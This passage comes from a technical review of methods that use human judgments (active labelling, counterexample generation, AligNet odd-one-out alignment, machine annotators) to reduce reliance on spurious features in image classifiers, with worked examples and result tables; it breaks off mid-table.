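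This tends to pick out images whose features conflict. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a landbird subtracts 2, and water and land backgrounds do the same. A waterbird on water then scores 4, which gives a probability of 98%. A waterbird on land scores 0, which gives 50%, so it goes to the front of the queue. In the experiment, the program selected birds on the wrong background far more often than chance would.

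The table compares this procedure with labelling random images. The third column shows how many times fewer labels the procedure needed to match the final accuracy of random labelling.

| Data set | Gain in accuracy | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam (animals in camera-trap photographs) | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson (people, usually near buildings and not trees) | 2 points | 1.6 times |
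| Amazon reviews (number of stars) | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The fivefold saving is the best of four results and comes from the only data set with artificially pasted backgrounds. On the other three, which use natural photographs or text, the saving was less than twofold.

Networks without pretraining did no better when they chose which images to have labelled than when the images were random, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate the four combinations of bird and background much better using embeddings from pretrained networks than from networks without pretraining. This fits the example above, because a network that has learned only the background confidently misclassifies a waterbird on land and so never selects that image for labelling.

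### Making the answers count

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that just adding these human-labelled images to the training set is a weak way to teach the network. If 100 new images join 4,500 old ones, they make up about 2% of the loss, and a large network can memorise them without changing the rule it uses for the rest.

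Their method, CAML, keeps the new images separate:

loss = *E*(old images, *w*) + *E*(new images, *w* − *η* × gradient of *E*(old images, *w*))

*E* is the prediction error, *w* is the network's weights, and *η* is a step size. For the second term, the program takes a trial step of ordinary training on the old images and then measures the error on the new ones. The loss is low only if what the network learns from the old images also improves its predictions on the new ones. Learning more about backgrounds doesn't improve them when the new images include many waterbirds on land. In later rounds, the trial step uses the whole loss from the round before, so earlier answers still influence training.

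Chew and Wang started with 4,500 labelled images and added 100 in each of five rounds. The table gives accuracy on the images that break the spurious correlation, first with the new images simply added to the training set and then with CAML. "Dominoes" is the task with joined digits and photographs. BADGE is a standard method that selects images that the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from one another.

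| Choice of images | Exceptions among those chosen | Dominoes | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 25.4% → 29.1% | 43.8% → 57.8% |
| Least confident | 35.8% | 40.6% → 53.3% | 49.6% → 65.5% |
| BADGE | 30.0% | 40.5% → 54.9% | 39.1% → 69.0% |

On Waterbirds, choosing low-confidence images and simply adding them to the training set gained only six points over choosing images at random, so the large benefit Tamkin and colleagues found seems to depend on starting with few labels. CAML helped in every row. It gained 14 points on Waterbirds even with random images, few of which were exceptions, so part of its benefit does not come from well-chosen questions. CAML requires extra computation, which grows with the number of rounds.

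### Generating the conflicting image

These methods all need a pool of images in which the two features sometimes conflict. The method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* creates such images instead. An image generator changes each training image until the classifier assigns it to another class, and a teacher judges whether the change was legitimate. If it was not, the changed image is added to the training set with its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats.

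The teacher need not know in advance what the classifier relies on, because the pair of pictures shows what changed its answer. The share of changed pictures that the teacher accepts as legitimate also indicates when to stop.

The researchers compared four teachers:

- A human teacher saw each pair of pictures and chose whether to add or discard the changed one.
- An oracle teacher was a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. It added a changed picture if its own answer differed from the classifier's.
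- A mask teacher checked whether the change lay mainly inside the region of the core feature.
- A random teacher added or discarded pictures by chance.

This comparison used images of a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determined the label, and the background's brightness was correlated with it. After one round, the oracle had improved the classifier most. The human and mask teachers had also improved it, while the random teacher had reduced it to guessing.

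A person can easily see which of two grey areas has changed, so the test gives little evidence about harder judgments, such as whether a tissue sample still shows a tumour. It also used a weaker spurious correlation (0.6) than the main experiments (0.96).

The main experiments relied on the oracle. With 1,000 training images, mean group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiles with a copyright tag, and from 55.3% to 78.7% on Camelyon17. The method still worked when the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly, so it does not need training images in which the two disagree. But anyone with the data to train such an oracle could use it as the classifier. These results show what the method can do with nearly perfect answers, which a human teacher would have to give one picture at a time. The researchers consider this impractical for experiments that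 need feedback on thousands of images.

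## AligNet: training on judgments of which image is the odd one out

Most of the methods so far correct a model for one set of classes. Training on odd-one-out judgments is more general because it changes the embedding, which affects every classifier that later uses it. For each judgment, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a method called AligNet to retrain several vision models on odd-one-out judgments. One model first learns to imitate people's choices. This surrogate teacher then produces millions more choices, from which other models learn.

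### The task and the THINGS data

Lampinen and Greff, two members of the team, give examples of the task in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025). Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models all pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. An odd-one-out judgment can therefore penalise a model's use of a spurious feature even if nobody has identified that feature.

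The human judgments come from THINGS, a collection of object images that Martin Hebart and colleagues assembled for cognitive science. 12,340 people picked the odd one out in 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, with one photograph per object. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart and colleagues chose the triplets at random, so most contain three unrelated objects, and people's choices mainly reflect broad distinctions, such as that between animals and tools.

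A model that guesses at random picks the same image as a person a third of the time. The noise ceiling is 66.67%, because people often disagree about which of the three images is the odd one out.

### From embeddings to choices

The similarity *S* of two images is the dot product of their embeddings: multiply each entry of one by the matching entry of the other, then add up the results. A triplet contains three pairs, and the model's odd one out is the image that does not belong to the most similar pair. The similarities also give probabilities:

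probability that images 1 and 2 are the closest pair = exp(*S*₁₂) / [exp(*S*₁₂) + exp(*S*₁₃) + exp(*S*₂₃)]

An invented embedding has two entries, the first for ducks and the second for water. A duck on a lake is (1, 2), a duck on a lawn is (1, 0), and an empty lake is (0, 2). The two ducks have a similarity of 1, the two lakes have a similarity of 4, and the duck on the lawn and the empty lake have a similarity of 0. The model pairs the two lakes with a probability of 93.6%, so it picks the duck on the lawn as the odd one out. Suppose 70% of people would pick the empty lake, 25% the duck on the lawn, and 5% the duck on the lake.

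An affine map can bring the model closer to these people. It multiplies every embedding by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed list of numbers *b*. In this example it only has to stretch the duck entry and shrink the water entry. There are two ways to measure the remaining error:

hard loss = − log(probability of the image that a person picked)

soft loss = sum over the three images of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

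Here *p* is the share of people who would pick an image, and *q* is the model's probability of picking it. Training averages the loss over all triplets. The hard loss in the table is for one person who picked the empty lake.

| Duck entry | Water entry | Empty lake | Duck on lawn | Duck on lake | Hard loss | Soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% | 3.07 | 1.62 |
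| × 2 | × 0.5 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| × 1.62 | × 0.63 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.36 | 0 |

The hard loss is lower for the map in the second row, which makes the model far more certain than people are. The soft loss is lower for the map in the third row, which reproduces people's disagreement.

### The surrogate teacher

Muttenthaler and colleagues used SigLIP-So400m, a Google model that learned by matching images with captions, as the teacher. They left its weights unchanged and fitted only an affine map of its 1,152-dimensional embeddings.

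The soft loss requires the share of people who would pick each image, but THINGS records only single choices. The researchers estimated the shares with VICE, an earlier statistical model of the THINGS judgments. VICE gives each object a mean and a variance on each of a set of dimensions. For each triplet, it samples the three objects' positions on these dimensions 50 times, computes the choice probabilities each time and averages them. The "human uncertainty" that the teacher learns is therefore inferred from people's choices across many triplets rather than measured directly.

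The complete objective for the map is:

soft loss + *λ* × sum of squared entries of (*W* − *w̄I*)

*I* is the identity matrix, and *w̄* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*. Multiplying by *w̄I* stretches all entries equally and leaves each image's nearest neighbours unchanged. The penalty keeps *W* close to this uniform stretch, so the map preserves fine distinctions the model has already learned, such as those between breeds of dog. In the duck example, the penalty is 1.13 for the second row and 0.49 for the third.

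The map raised the teacher's accuracy on held-out THINGS triplets from 44.24% to 61.7%, not far below the noise ceiling of 66.67%.

### Ten million choices from the teacher

Lampinen and Greff explain that large models fine-tuned directly on THINGS immediately overfit such a small set of images and forget much of what they had learned. A supplement to the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of direct fine-tuning on two models. It nearly always made them worse than before at recognising ImageNet classes from one example each. Even on THINGS itself, they did less well than with AligNet.

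AligNet therefore uses the teacher to label new images:

1. Compute the teacher's adjusted embeddings for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and sort them into 500 clusters of similar images.
2. Draw two images at random from one cluster and a third from another. Repeat this until there are ten million triplets.
3. Record the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.
4. Fine-tune all the weights of another model, the student, to reproduce these probabilities.

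The student's loss is:

average over triplets of [sum over the three pairs of *t* × log(*t* / *s*)] + *λ* × sum of squared changes in the weights

Here *t* and *s* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a pair. The second term keeps the student close to its original state. Before computing *s*, the researchers divide the student's similarities by 100, so where the teacher's similarities differ by 3, the student's must differ by 300 to match.

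Students trained on completely random triplets did consistently worse on new tasks than those trained on triplets chosen using clusters. Drawing two images from one ImageNet class and one from another worked as well as using clusters, but clusters do not require labels.

### Agreement with people at three levels

THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so the researchers collected a new data set, Levels, using ImageNet photographs. They recruited 508 people online and kept the answers of 473, excluding those who failed attention checks or often ran out of time. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point if it picks the same image as the majority. The last column gives the noise ceiling, which is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

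| Level | The three images | Original models | AligNet models | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | from three categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(The 93.2% is probably a misprint for 94.2%, the supplement's figure. The same model had scored 93.7% before fine-tuning, and the paper reports a small improvement.)

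The gains were largest at the coarse level, as the researchers had predicted. Some models had done little better than guessing at that level before fine-tuning. At the fine level, every model improved except DINOv1, which had been the best before fine-tuning. Any gain at this level is surprising because THINGS has only one photograph per object, and so no information about differences within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the teacher's own fine distinctions combine well with the broad human ones.

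The gains may also depend on which objects THINGS covers. On an older set of similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet brought models closer to the human ratings for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few objects of those kinds.

They also gave the Levels triplets to two of Google's multimodal language models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% at the coarse level, 61.3% at the fine level and 89.9% at class boundaries. It did about as well as the better vision models before fine-tuning, but clearly worse than every AligNet model at the coarse level.

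### How a model can score above the noise ceiling

At the coarse level, all the AligNet models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This doesn't mean that they judge similarity better than people, because a model that has learned the most common answer can give it without the individual quirks that lead people to differ from the majority.

Suppose each person has a 60% chance of picking the most popular image in every triplet and a 20% chance of picking each of the others. A model that always picks the most popular image agrees with the majority of five people 77% of the time, if ties are broken at random. A person agrees with the majority of the other four only 49% of the time. The model also has a slight advantage because it is compared with the majority of five answers, which is a little more stable than the majority of four.

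The THINGS figure of 66.67% is a stricter limit than the noise ceiling on Levels, because the target on THINGS is one person's choice and no model can predict individual quirks. The Levels ceiling only describes how a typical person would do. A high score on Levels also shows only that a model agrees with the majority.

### Human hesitation and model uncertainty

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the models were uncertain about the same triplets as people were. They measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three probabilities, which is 1.10 when all three are equal and falls towards zero as one of them approaches 100%. In the duck example, the entropy is 0.27 for the second row and 0.75 for the third.

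The researchers used response times to gauge people's uncertainty. The median was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine ones and 3.25 for coarse ones. People tended to take longer on triplets they disagreed about (correlations of 0.33 to 0.44), so response time is a reasonable but rough sign of uncertainty.

At the coarse level, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times (correlations from −0.01 to 0.18). For the AligNet models, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.51. The teacher's training data included no response times, so this is good evidence that the estimated uncertainties partly reflect how unsure people were.

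### New tasks and unfamiliar images

The researchers tested whether the new embeddings are more useful by freezing each model and fitting a linear classifier to its embeddings. With one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. In the best case, DINOv2's accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

The four BREEDS data sets test distribution shift by using different subtypes of each class for training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet raised accuracy on all four data sets for every kind of model. It also raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

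The robustness results in the supplement are more mixed. The average gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, but only 1.8 on blurred or noisy images and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions. SigLIP models got slightly worse on the last two. Better models seem to gain less from AligNet. For SigLIP 2, a stronger successor from 2025, the effect on all these variants of ImageNet was negligible or harmful, although AligNet still usually helped it on BREEDS and when it had few examples to learn from.

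Among networks trained on ImageNet labels, however, larger ones gained more. With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the smallest of three vision transformers, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest.

None of these tests measures worst-group accuracy on data like Waterbirds. BREEDS changes the subtype of the object but does not pair objects with misleading backgrounds. The results therefore suggest that the embeddings organise objects better, but do not show how much AligNet reduces reliance on a particular spurious feature.

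### How much of the gain comes from human judgments?

AligNet students learn both from people's choices and from SigLIP-So400m, a stronger model than most of the students. To separate the two influences, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with an unaligned teacher, leaving out the map fitted to human choices. They also fitted the affine map to each student's own embeddings without fine-tuning the student. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

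| Model | Original | Unaligned teacher | Affine map only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

For agreement with people, the human judgments are clearly essential. With the unaligned teacher, DINOv2 even got slightly worse.

The third column also gives evidence of what the models had already learned. An affine map, which can only stretch, shrink and mix the entries of an embedding, brought SigLIP and DINOv2 almost to the level of AligNet. Their embeddings must therefore already have contained most of the distinctions people make, but given them the wrong weight. The ViT-B needed changes to all its weights, which suggests that training on ImageNet labels had not produced those distinctions in a usable form. Last-layer retraining exploits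 the same difference between learning a feature and relying on it.

The human judgments matter much less for one-shot classification, where they contributed only a small part of the gain. Students of the unaligned teacher did nearly as well as students of the aligned teacher. The aligned teacher's students did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data set, a small but statistically significant advantage. The supplement attributes most of the improvement over the original models to the teacher and the method of copying it. The results still support the main paper's claim that human-aligned embeddings generalise well from little data.

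The researchers report no such control for BREEDS or ImageNet-A. On one BREEDS test, however, some students outperformed their teacher, which the researchers regard as suggestive evidence that the human judgments mattered there.

A further experiment gives the clearest sign of what the judgments add. The team found the 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair from a single class, whose similarity differed most between the students of the two teachers. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the two photographs in each pair were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with similarity in the AligNet model and at −0.12 with similarity in the other, which seemed to rely more on colour and style. However, the team told people to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment tested only agreement about meaning.

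### Judgments that lower accuracy

In 2024, Sundaram and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other similarity judgments improved tasks such as estimating depth, counting objects and retrieving pictures of a particular object, but could make models worse at classifying natural images. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) confirmed this harm by fitting a linear classifier to the embeddings of a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgments about which images in a triplet look more alike.

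| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 77.0% | 86.8% |

The two methods differ in at least three ways that might explain why accuracy fell by seven points here but rose with AligNet. The judgments in NIGHTS are mainly about visual resemblance, whereas those in THINGS are mainly about what kind of thing an object is, which is closer to what a classifier needs. AligNet also penalises changes to the student's weights. Its triplets consist of ImageNet photographs, which could help on ImageNet in particular, though models that had already trained on ImageNet improved too. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. Knowing only that a model was aligned with human similarity judgments is not enough to predict whether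 its accuracy will rise or fall.

### Are aligned features easier to understand?

Muttenthaler and colleagues present their work as a step towards more interpretable systems, but they did not test whether people understand the new features better. Colin, Oliver and Serre ran such a test, and the last column of the table above shows the results. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's embedding into features. They showed participants each feature using an artificial image that activates it strongly and nine photographs with heatmaps. The 119 participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. They scored significantly higher with the fine-tuned DINOv2 than with either of the other models, which did not differ significantly from each other.

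This result supports the hope that alignment helps, but it comes from only one aligned model. The fine-tuned features also responded to smaller areas of the image and looked less rich. The researchers suggest that this narrower focus could explain the loss of accuracy.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) extended the clicking test to six vision transformers and added a test in which people described each feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. None of the six models had been trained on human similarity judgments, so the study compares models whose differences arose without that training.

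Features that responded to small areas were the easiest to locate (correlation 0.91 across the six models). Models that agreed more with people on THINGS also scored higher in the clicking test (0.84). The correlation was weaker for agreement at the coarse level of Levels (0.71, not significant). Models that agreed more with people on NIGHTS did not score higher (−0.41, not significant), and neither did models that agreed more with people about which regions of an image matter.

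The result for NIGHTS seems surprising given the first study, in which fine-tuning on NIGHTS made features much easier to locate. The size of the area could explain both results, because fine-tuning on NIGHTS made the features more local, which may have helped people more than the agreement itself did.

The positive result for THINGS is less secure than it appears, because the AligNet measurements show the opposite. The next table combines the two teams' figures for the four models, or types of model, that both tested.

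| Model | THINGS accuracy, Muttenthaler and colleagues | Clicking score, Colin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 34.9% | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 39.3% | 80.3 |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 71.0 |

In these figures, the models that agree most with people have the hardest features to locate. The two teams probably used differently trained versions of the ViTs and may have computed similarity differently. But a correlation across six models that depends on such choices is weak support for the idea that broad agreement with people makes features understandable. Nobody seems to have tested this idea directly by comparing an AligNet model with its original version in the clicking task.

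### Do aligned models grow more alike?

The models in the AligNet study arranged the same images very differently from one another before fine-tuning, but much more alike afterwards. In the ViT-B's embedding, lizards originally lay close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they lay closer to other animals. Fine-tuning tended to move images from the same narrow category closer together and images from unrelated categories further apart.

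Some of this convergence is unavoidable, since all the students copied one teacher. But the students also converged on the judgments of people who had no part in the training. In one older data set, people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The original models' correlations with these judgments ranged from 0.04 to 0.49, and after AligNet they were all between 0.74 and 0.75.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found a related pattern without aligning any models. They compared 162 vision models on 22,248 THINGS photographs in four steps:

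1. For each model, compute a table of the similarities between all pairs of photographs.
2. Approximate the table by 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more.
3. Match each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model.
4. Average the strength of these matches, after subtracting what chance would produce.

The resulting universality score is near 0 for a dimension that only one model has and near 1 for one that all models share. The highest score was 0.54. People looked at the 64 photographs with the largest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. They found nothing in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly stood for kinds of objects, such as animals or food.

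Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgments and the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. This fits the AligNet finding that models become more alike as they come closer to people, and it indicates that ordinary training already produces some human-like structure. However, Mahner and colleagues found that none of architecture, training objective, training data, size or accuracy explained which models had more of this structure, so they could not say how to produce it. AligNet provides a way to do so, at least for the distinctions that THINGS covers.

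### One similarity for every context

An embedding gives each pair of images a single similarity score, but people can compare the same pair in different ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their models don't account for context. The instructions for Levels told participants they could choose by meaning or by appearance.

In an invented example, a person shown a rubber duck, a brown duck and a bath sponge might pair the two ducks. The same person might pair the rubber duck with the sponge if the third object were a lemon, because both belong in the bath. If the choice were between the rubber duck, the lemon and the brown duck, the person might pair the rubber duck with the lemon, because both are yellow. No fixed similarities can reproduce all three choices, because the rubber duck would have to be more similar to the brown duck than to the sponge, more similar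 to the sponge than to the lemon, and more similar to the lemon than to the brown duck.

For such choices, the teacher can at best fit a compromise and assign less certain probabilities. Some of what AligNet treats as uncertainty may therefore be people consistently changing their criterion from one triplet to the next. It is hard to tell the two apart in the THINGS data, because people gave only their choices and not their reasons.

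## How much human work each method takes

The odd-one-out data in THINGS came from 12,340 people, whereas DivDis can choose between two rules with a single label. The table compares the human work behind the seven cases. Its row on marking regions describes CYBORG's face experiment, and its row on concepts describes the bird photographs.

| Case | Question to the person | People and judgments | One judgment covers | Needed beforehand |
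|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking regions | Which face is real, and which parts show it? | 363 people, 10,750 annotations | one image | the correct label |
| ClickMe | Which parts best identify this object? | 1,235 people, 472,946 maps | one image | the object's category |
| CRAYON | Is the highlight mainly on the bird? | 5,893 people, about 69,000 answers | one image, or one patch that excites a neuron | which object should count |
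| Salient ImageNet | Is this pattern part of the main object? | five workers per pattern, 5,800 answers | one feature in a whole class | a definition of the class |
| Concept bottleneck | Does this bird have a hooked bill? | about 1.3 million labels | one concept in one image | the full list of concepts |
| HappyFaces and DivDis | What is the label of this image? | no real people; 1 to 16 existing labels in DivDis | a choice between two or more rules | unlabelled images in which the features conflict |
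| AligNet | Which image is the odd one out? | 12,340 people, 4.7 million choices | a relation between three images | which objects to include |

The counts are only a rough guide to effort, since answering yes or no is quicker than painting a map. They also leave out preparation. For example, DivDis works best when the features conflict at a suitable rate in the unlabelled images, and finding that rate takes more labels.

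Some of the work also goes to waste. Boyd and colleagues used a face annotation only if the annotator had correctly picked out the real face, which people find hard. Koh and colleagues merged 1.3 million bird labels by majority vote into 22,400, one for each pair of concept and species.

### The hours behind the maps

ClickMe's 472,946 rounds lasted at most seven seconds each. That makes at most 920 hours in total, or 17 seconds for each of the 196,499 images. About half of the rounds ran to the time limit, so the total was at least 460 hours. These figures cover only the painting, not the time between rounds or the work of running the contests. At 17 seconds per image, larger collections would take:

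| Images | Hours | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196,499 (ClickMe) | 920 | 0.5 |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 6,000 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 4.7 million | 2,300 |

Mapping all of ImageNet is therefore manageable. Mapping a billion images, however, would take more than six million people painting as long as the average ClickMe player, who painted for at most 45 minutes. But not every image needs a map. The neural harmonizer improved networks using maps for only 15% of ImageNet, and mapping the same share of a billion images would take about 700,000 hours. Nobody seems to have established how small the share can be.

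The number of possible comparisons between images grows faster. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 = 1.06 billion triplets, and doubling the number of objects would give eight times as many triplets. If each choice took 3.25 seconds, the median for broad distinctions in the Levels data, the 4.7 million choices in THINGS would have taken about 4,200 hours. That is less than half a percent of the possible choices, and making all 1.06 billion would take about 960,000 hours.

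Researchers don't need to collect every possible choice, because a choice about a tapir, a sheep and a cake also gives information about other animals and other food. Fitting AligNet's teacher meant setting about 1.3 million numbers (a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix and 1,152 offsets), fewer than the number of choices available.

Neuhaus and colleagues spent 13 hours judging features from all 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for harmful spurious ones. Mapping every image would take more than 400 times as long.

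### Ways to save work and the errors they bring

One way to save work is to ask simpler questions, as CRAYON does, but simple answers contain less information. A "no", for example, does not show where the right feature is. Some answers will also be wrong, so CRAYON uses a map only when two people agree, and Salient ImageNet takes the majority of five answers. If each person answers wrongly 20% of the time, independently of the others, CRAYON's rule would keep 68% of the images, and 5.9% of the answers kept would be wrong. Salient ImageNet's rule would keep every item, and 5.8% of the majority answers would be wrong. Two answers that agree are therefore almost as reliable as a majority of five. Neither rule catches a mistake that everyone makes, such as accepting a highlight on a digit when the classifier is actually using its colour.

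Eye tracking can eliminate the extra work, as it did for the radiologists in the CYBORG study. However, *VISER* (2026), a study on detecting fake irises, found that eye-tracking maps were usually more spread out than hand-drawn ones. The researchers blurred the drawings to different degrees because the spread itself can affect a model's performance.

Instructions to annotators can also add errors. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) notes that annotators in earlier biometric work had to mark five regions per image. It also warns that maps from people of varying skill can push a model towards features an expert would ignore.

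When people judge features instead of images, each answer affects many images, so a mistake does more harm and a correct answer does more good. Wrongly marking a duck's head as irrelevant in one photograph affects one image among the thousand or more in its class, whereas wrongly judging "green head" to be spurious for drakes affects every drake with a green head, and adding more photographs does not dilute the mistake. Since there are few features to judge, it makes sense to pay several people to judge each one. In *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), the researchers made the judgments themselves by looking at five images per category, with help from Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and no independent judges checked their verdicts.

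A label that decides between two rules has a similarly wide effect, because the decision applies to every image on which the rules differ. Sixteen labels protect well against occasional mistakes, but they can't help if both rules are wrong.

When a surrogate teacher learns from millions of human choices, individual people's mistakes partly cancel out. But if the teacher consistently misjudges some kind of image, its ten million labels repeat the mistake and every student learns it. Such mistakes are most likely where there is little human data. For example, the odd-one-out task in THINGS used only one photograph of each object, so the teacher has no human judgments about two photographs of the same object.

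Replacing annotators with a vision-language model introduces the model's biases as well as those of whoever wrote its instructions. *Learning to Look* acknowledges this risk and suggests using several models as teachers, which would help only if the models make different mistakes.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge features. The model receives an original image, a version in which one learned feature has changed, and a map of the difference. If it classifies the change as spurious, the program gives the changed image the original's label and fine-tunes the classifier on it. If the model misclassified a core feature as spurious, wrong labels would enter the training data.

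### Machine annotators compared with people

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, reduced the human's part to a short description of each class:

1. An expert describes how to recognise each class.
2. A program selects the training images about which the classifier is most certain. Spurious features are often easy to learn, so these images are more likely to contain them.
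3. The program computes a saliency map for each image and divides the highlighted area into three to seven clusters.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compares each cluster with the image and the description and explains whether it is relevant. A second prompt turns the explanation into a yes or no.
5. The program marks the rejected clusters as irrelevant and fine-tunes the classifier with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

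The test used knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a hospital tag. Of the 256 images the program selected, 56% contained a tag, compared with 25% in a random selection. The next table compares three models as annotators. A rejection counts as correct if the rejected cluster contains part of the tag.

| Annotator | Correct rejections | Rise in worst-group accuracy | Price per million input tokens |
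|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points | $0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points | $2.50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points | $1.25 |

GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4o and its worst-group accuracy was four points higher, although that difference is within the variation between runs. GPT-5's perfect score is based only on the clusters it rejected, so it may have missed some tags. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's rejections were wrong and accuracy still rose, so part of the gain may not depend on correct annotation.

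Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to pick out the irrelevant clusters in knee X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The participants agreed with GPT-4o's choices in 88% of cases. They were familiar with medical imaging, but the study does not show whether doctors would agree as often. The method needs experts who can describe what they look for, which is difficult if they have learned to recognise a disease by intuition.

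On digits with grey squares in the corners, the same method came close to the result with exact masks. *Learning to Look* found a slightly larger difference on a similar test, where automated maps gave 96.2% accuracy and three methods that use human knowledge gave between 97.2% and 99.0%. On the coloured digits, automated maps gave 64.9% accuracy, higher than the other three methods, which reached at most 50.9%.

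Both tests with grey squares compare the machine with perfect knowledge of where the squares are, not with real annotators. Pesenti and colleagues found that real annotators are less exact, so a machine might compare better with them than it did in these tests. But in the CYBORG experiments, real human maps consistently beat automated outlines.

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared machine annotation with recordings of human gaze. The network learned to imitate an expert's driving in a simulator rather than to classify images. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, picked out the objects that mattered for each action, and a program turned their positions into maps. Training then penalised the network for responding to anything else.

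On routes not used in training, the average driving score was 12.2 without maps and 30.2 with machine-made maps. The best of several methods using human gaze scored about 1.7 points lower than the machine-made maps, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of 2.8, so the two sources were about equally good.

How the researchers built the maps mattered more than this difference. Their maps also include fading traces of objects from the previous four frames, and without these traces the score fell to 16.0. Gaze is an imperfect record of what people consider important, because they also notice things in their peripheral vision. The machine reassesses importance only when the set of visible objects changes, so it can miss a pedestrian who was already in view and then steps into the road.

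Machines may be less reliable when they judge features. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists independently judged 723 candidate features from inside a language model. The psychologists accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of those 138. It therefore found three quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they had rejected almost two thirds of its selections. The researchers then had a psychologist check the model's choices and referred uncertain cases to all three. These features concern text, so the rates may differ for images.

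Perceptual judgments can also be difficult for machines. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) reports that four small models remained poor at noticing what stands out in a pattern even after training on a million such examples. Larger and newer models may do better, and noticing what stands out differs from knowing what identifies an object.

### Combining a few human labels with a machine's embedding

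*Concepts Worth Having* uses people and machines for different things. People label the concepts in a few images, and a pretrained model supplies only its embedding. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the concepts in other images, giving more weight to labelled images that lie nearby:

similarity = *α*² × exp(−distance² / 2*ρ*²)

The training data determine *α* and *ρ*. If both are 1, a labelled image has a similarity of 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so the program can request human feedback on the concepts where that uncertainty is highest.

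The researchers used existing human labels for 340 images, which made up between 0.7% and 7% of each training set. For the birds, this meant at most 38,000 concept labels instead of about 540,000. The table gives F1 scores for the predicted concepts. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The table's hybrid uses CLIP's embedding.

| Source of concept labels | Birds | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes |
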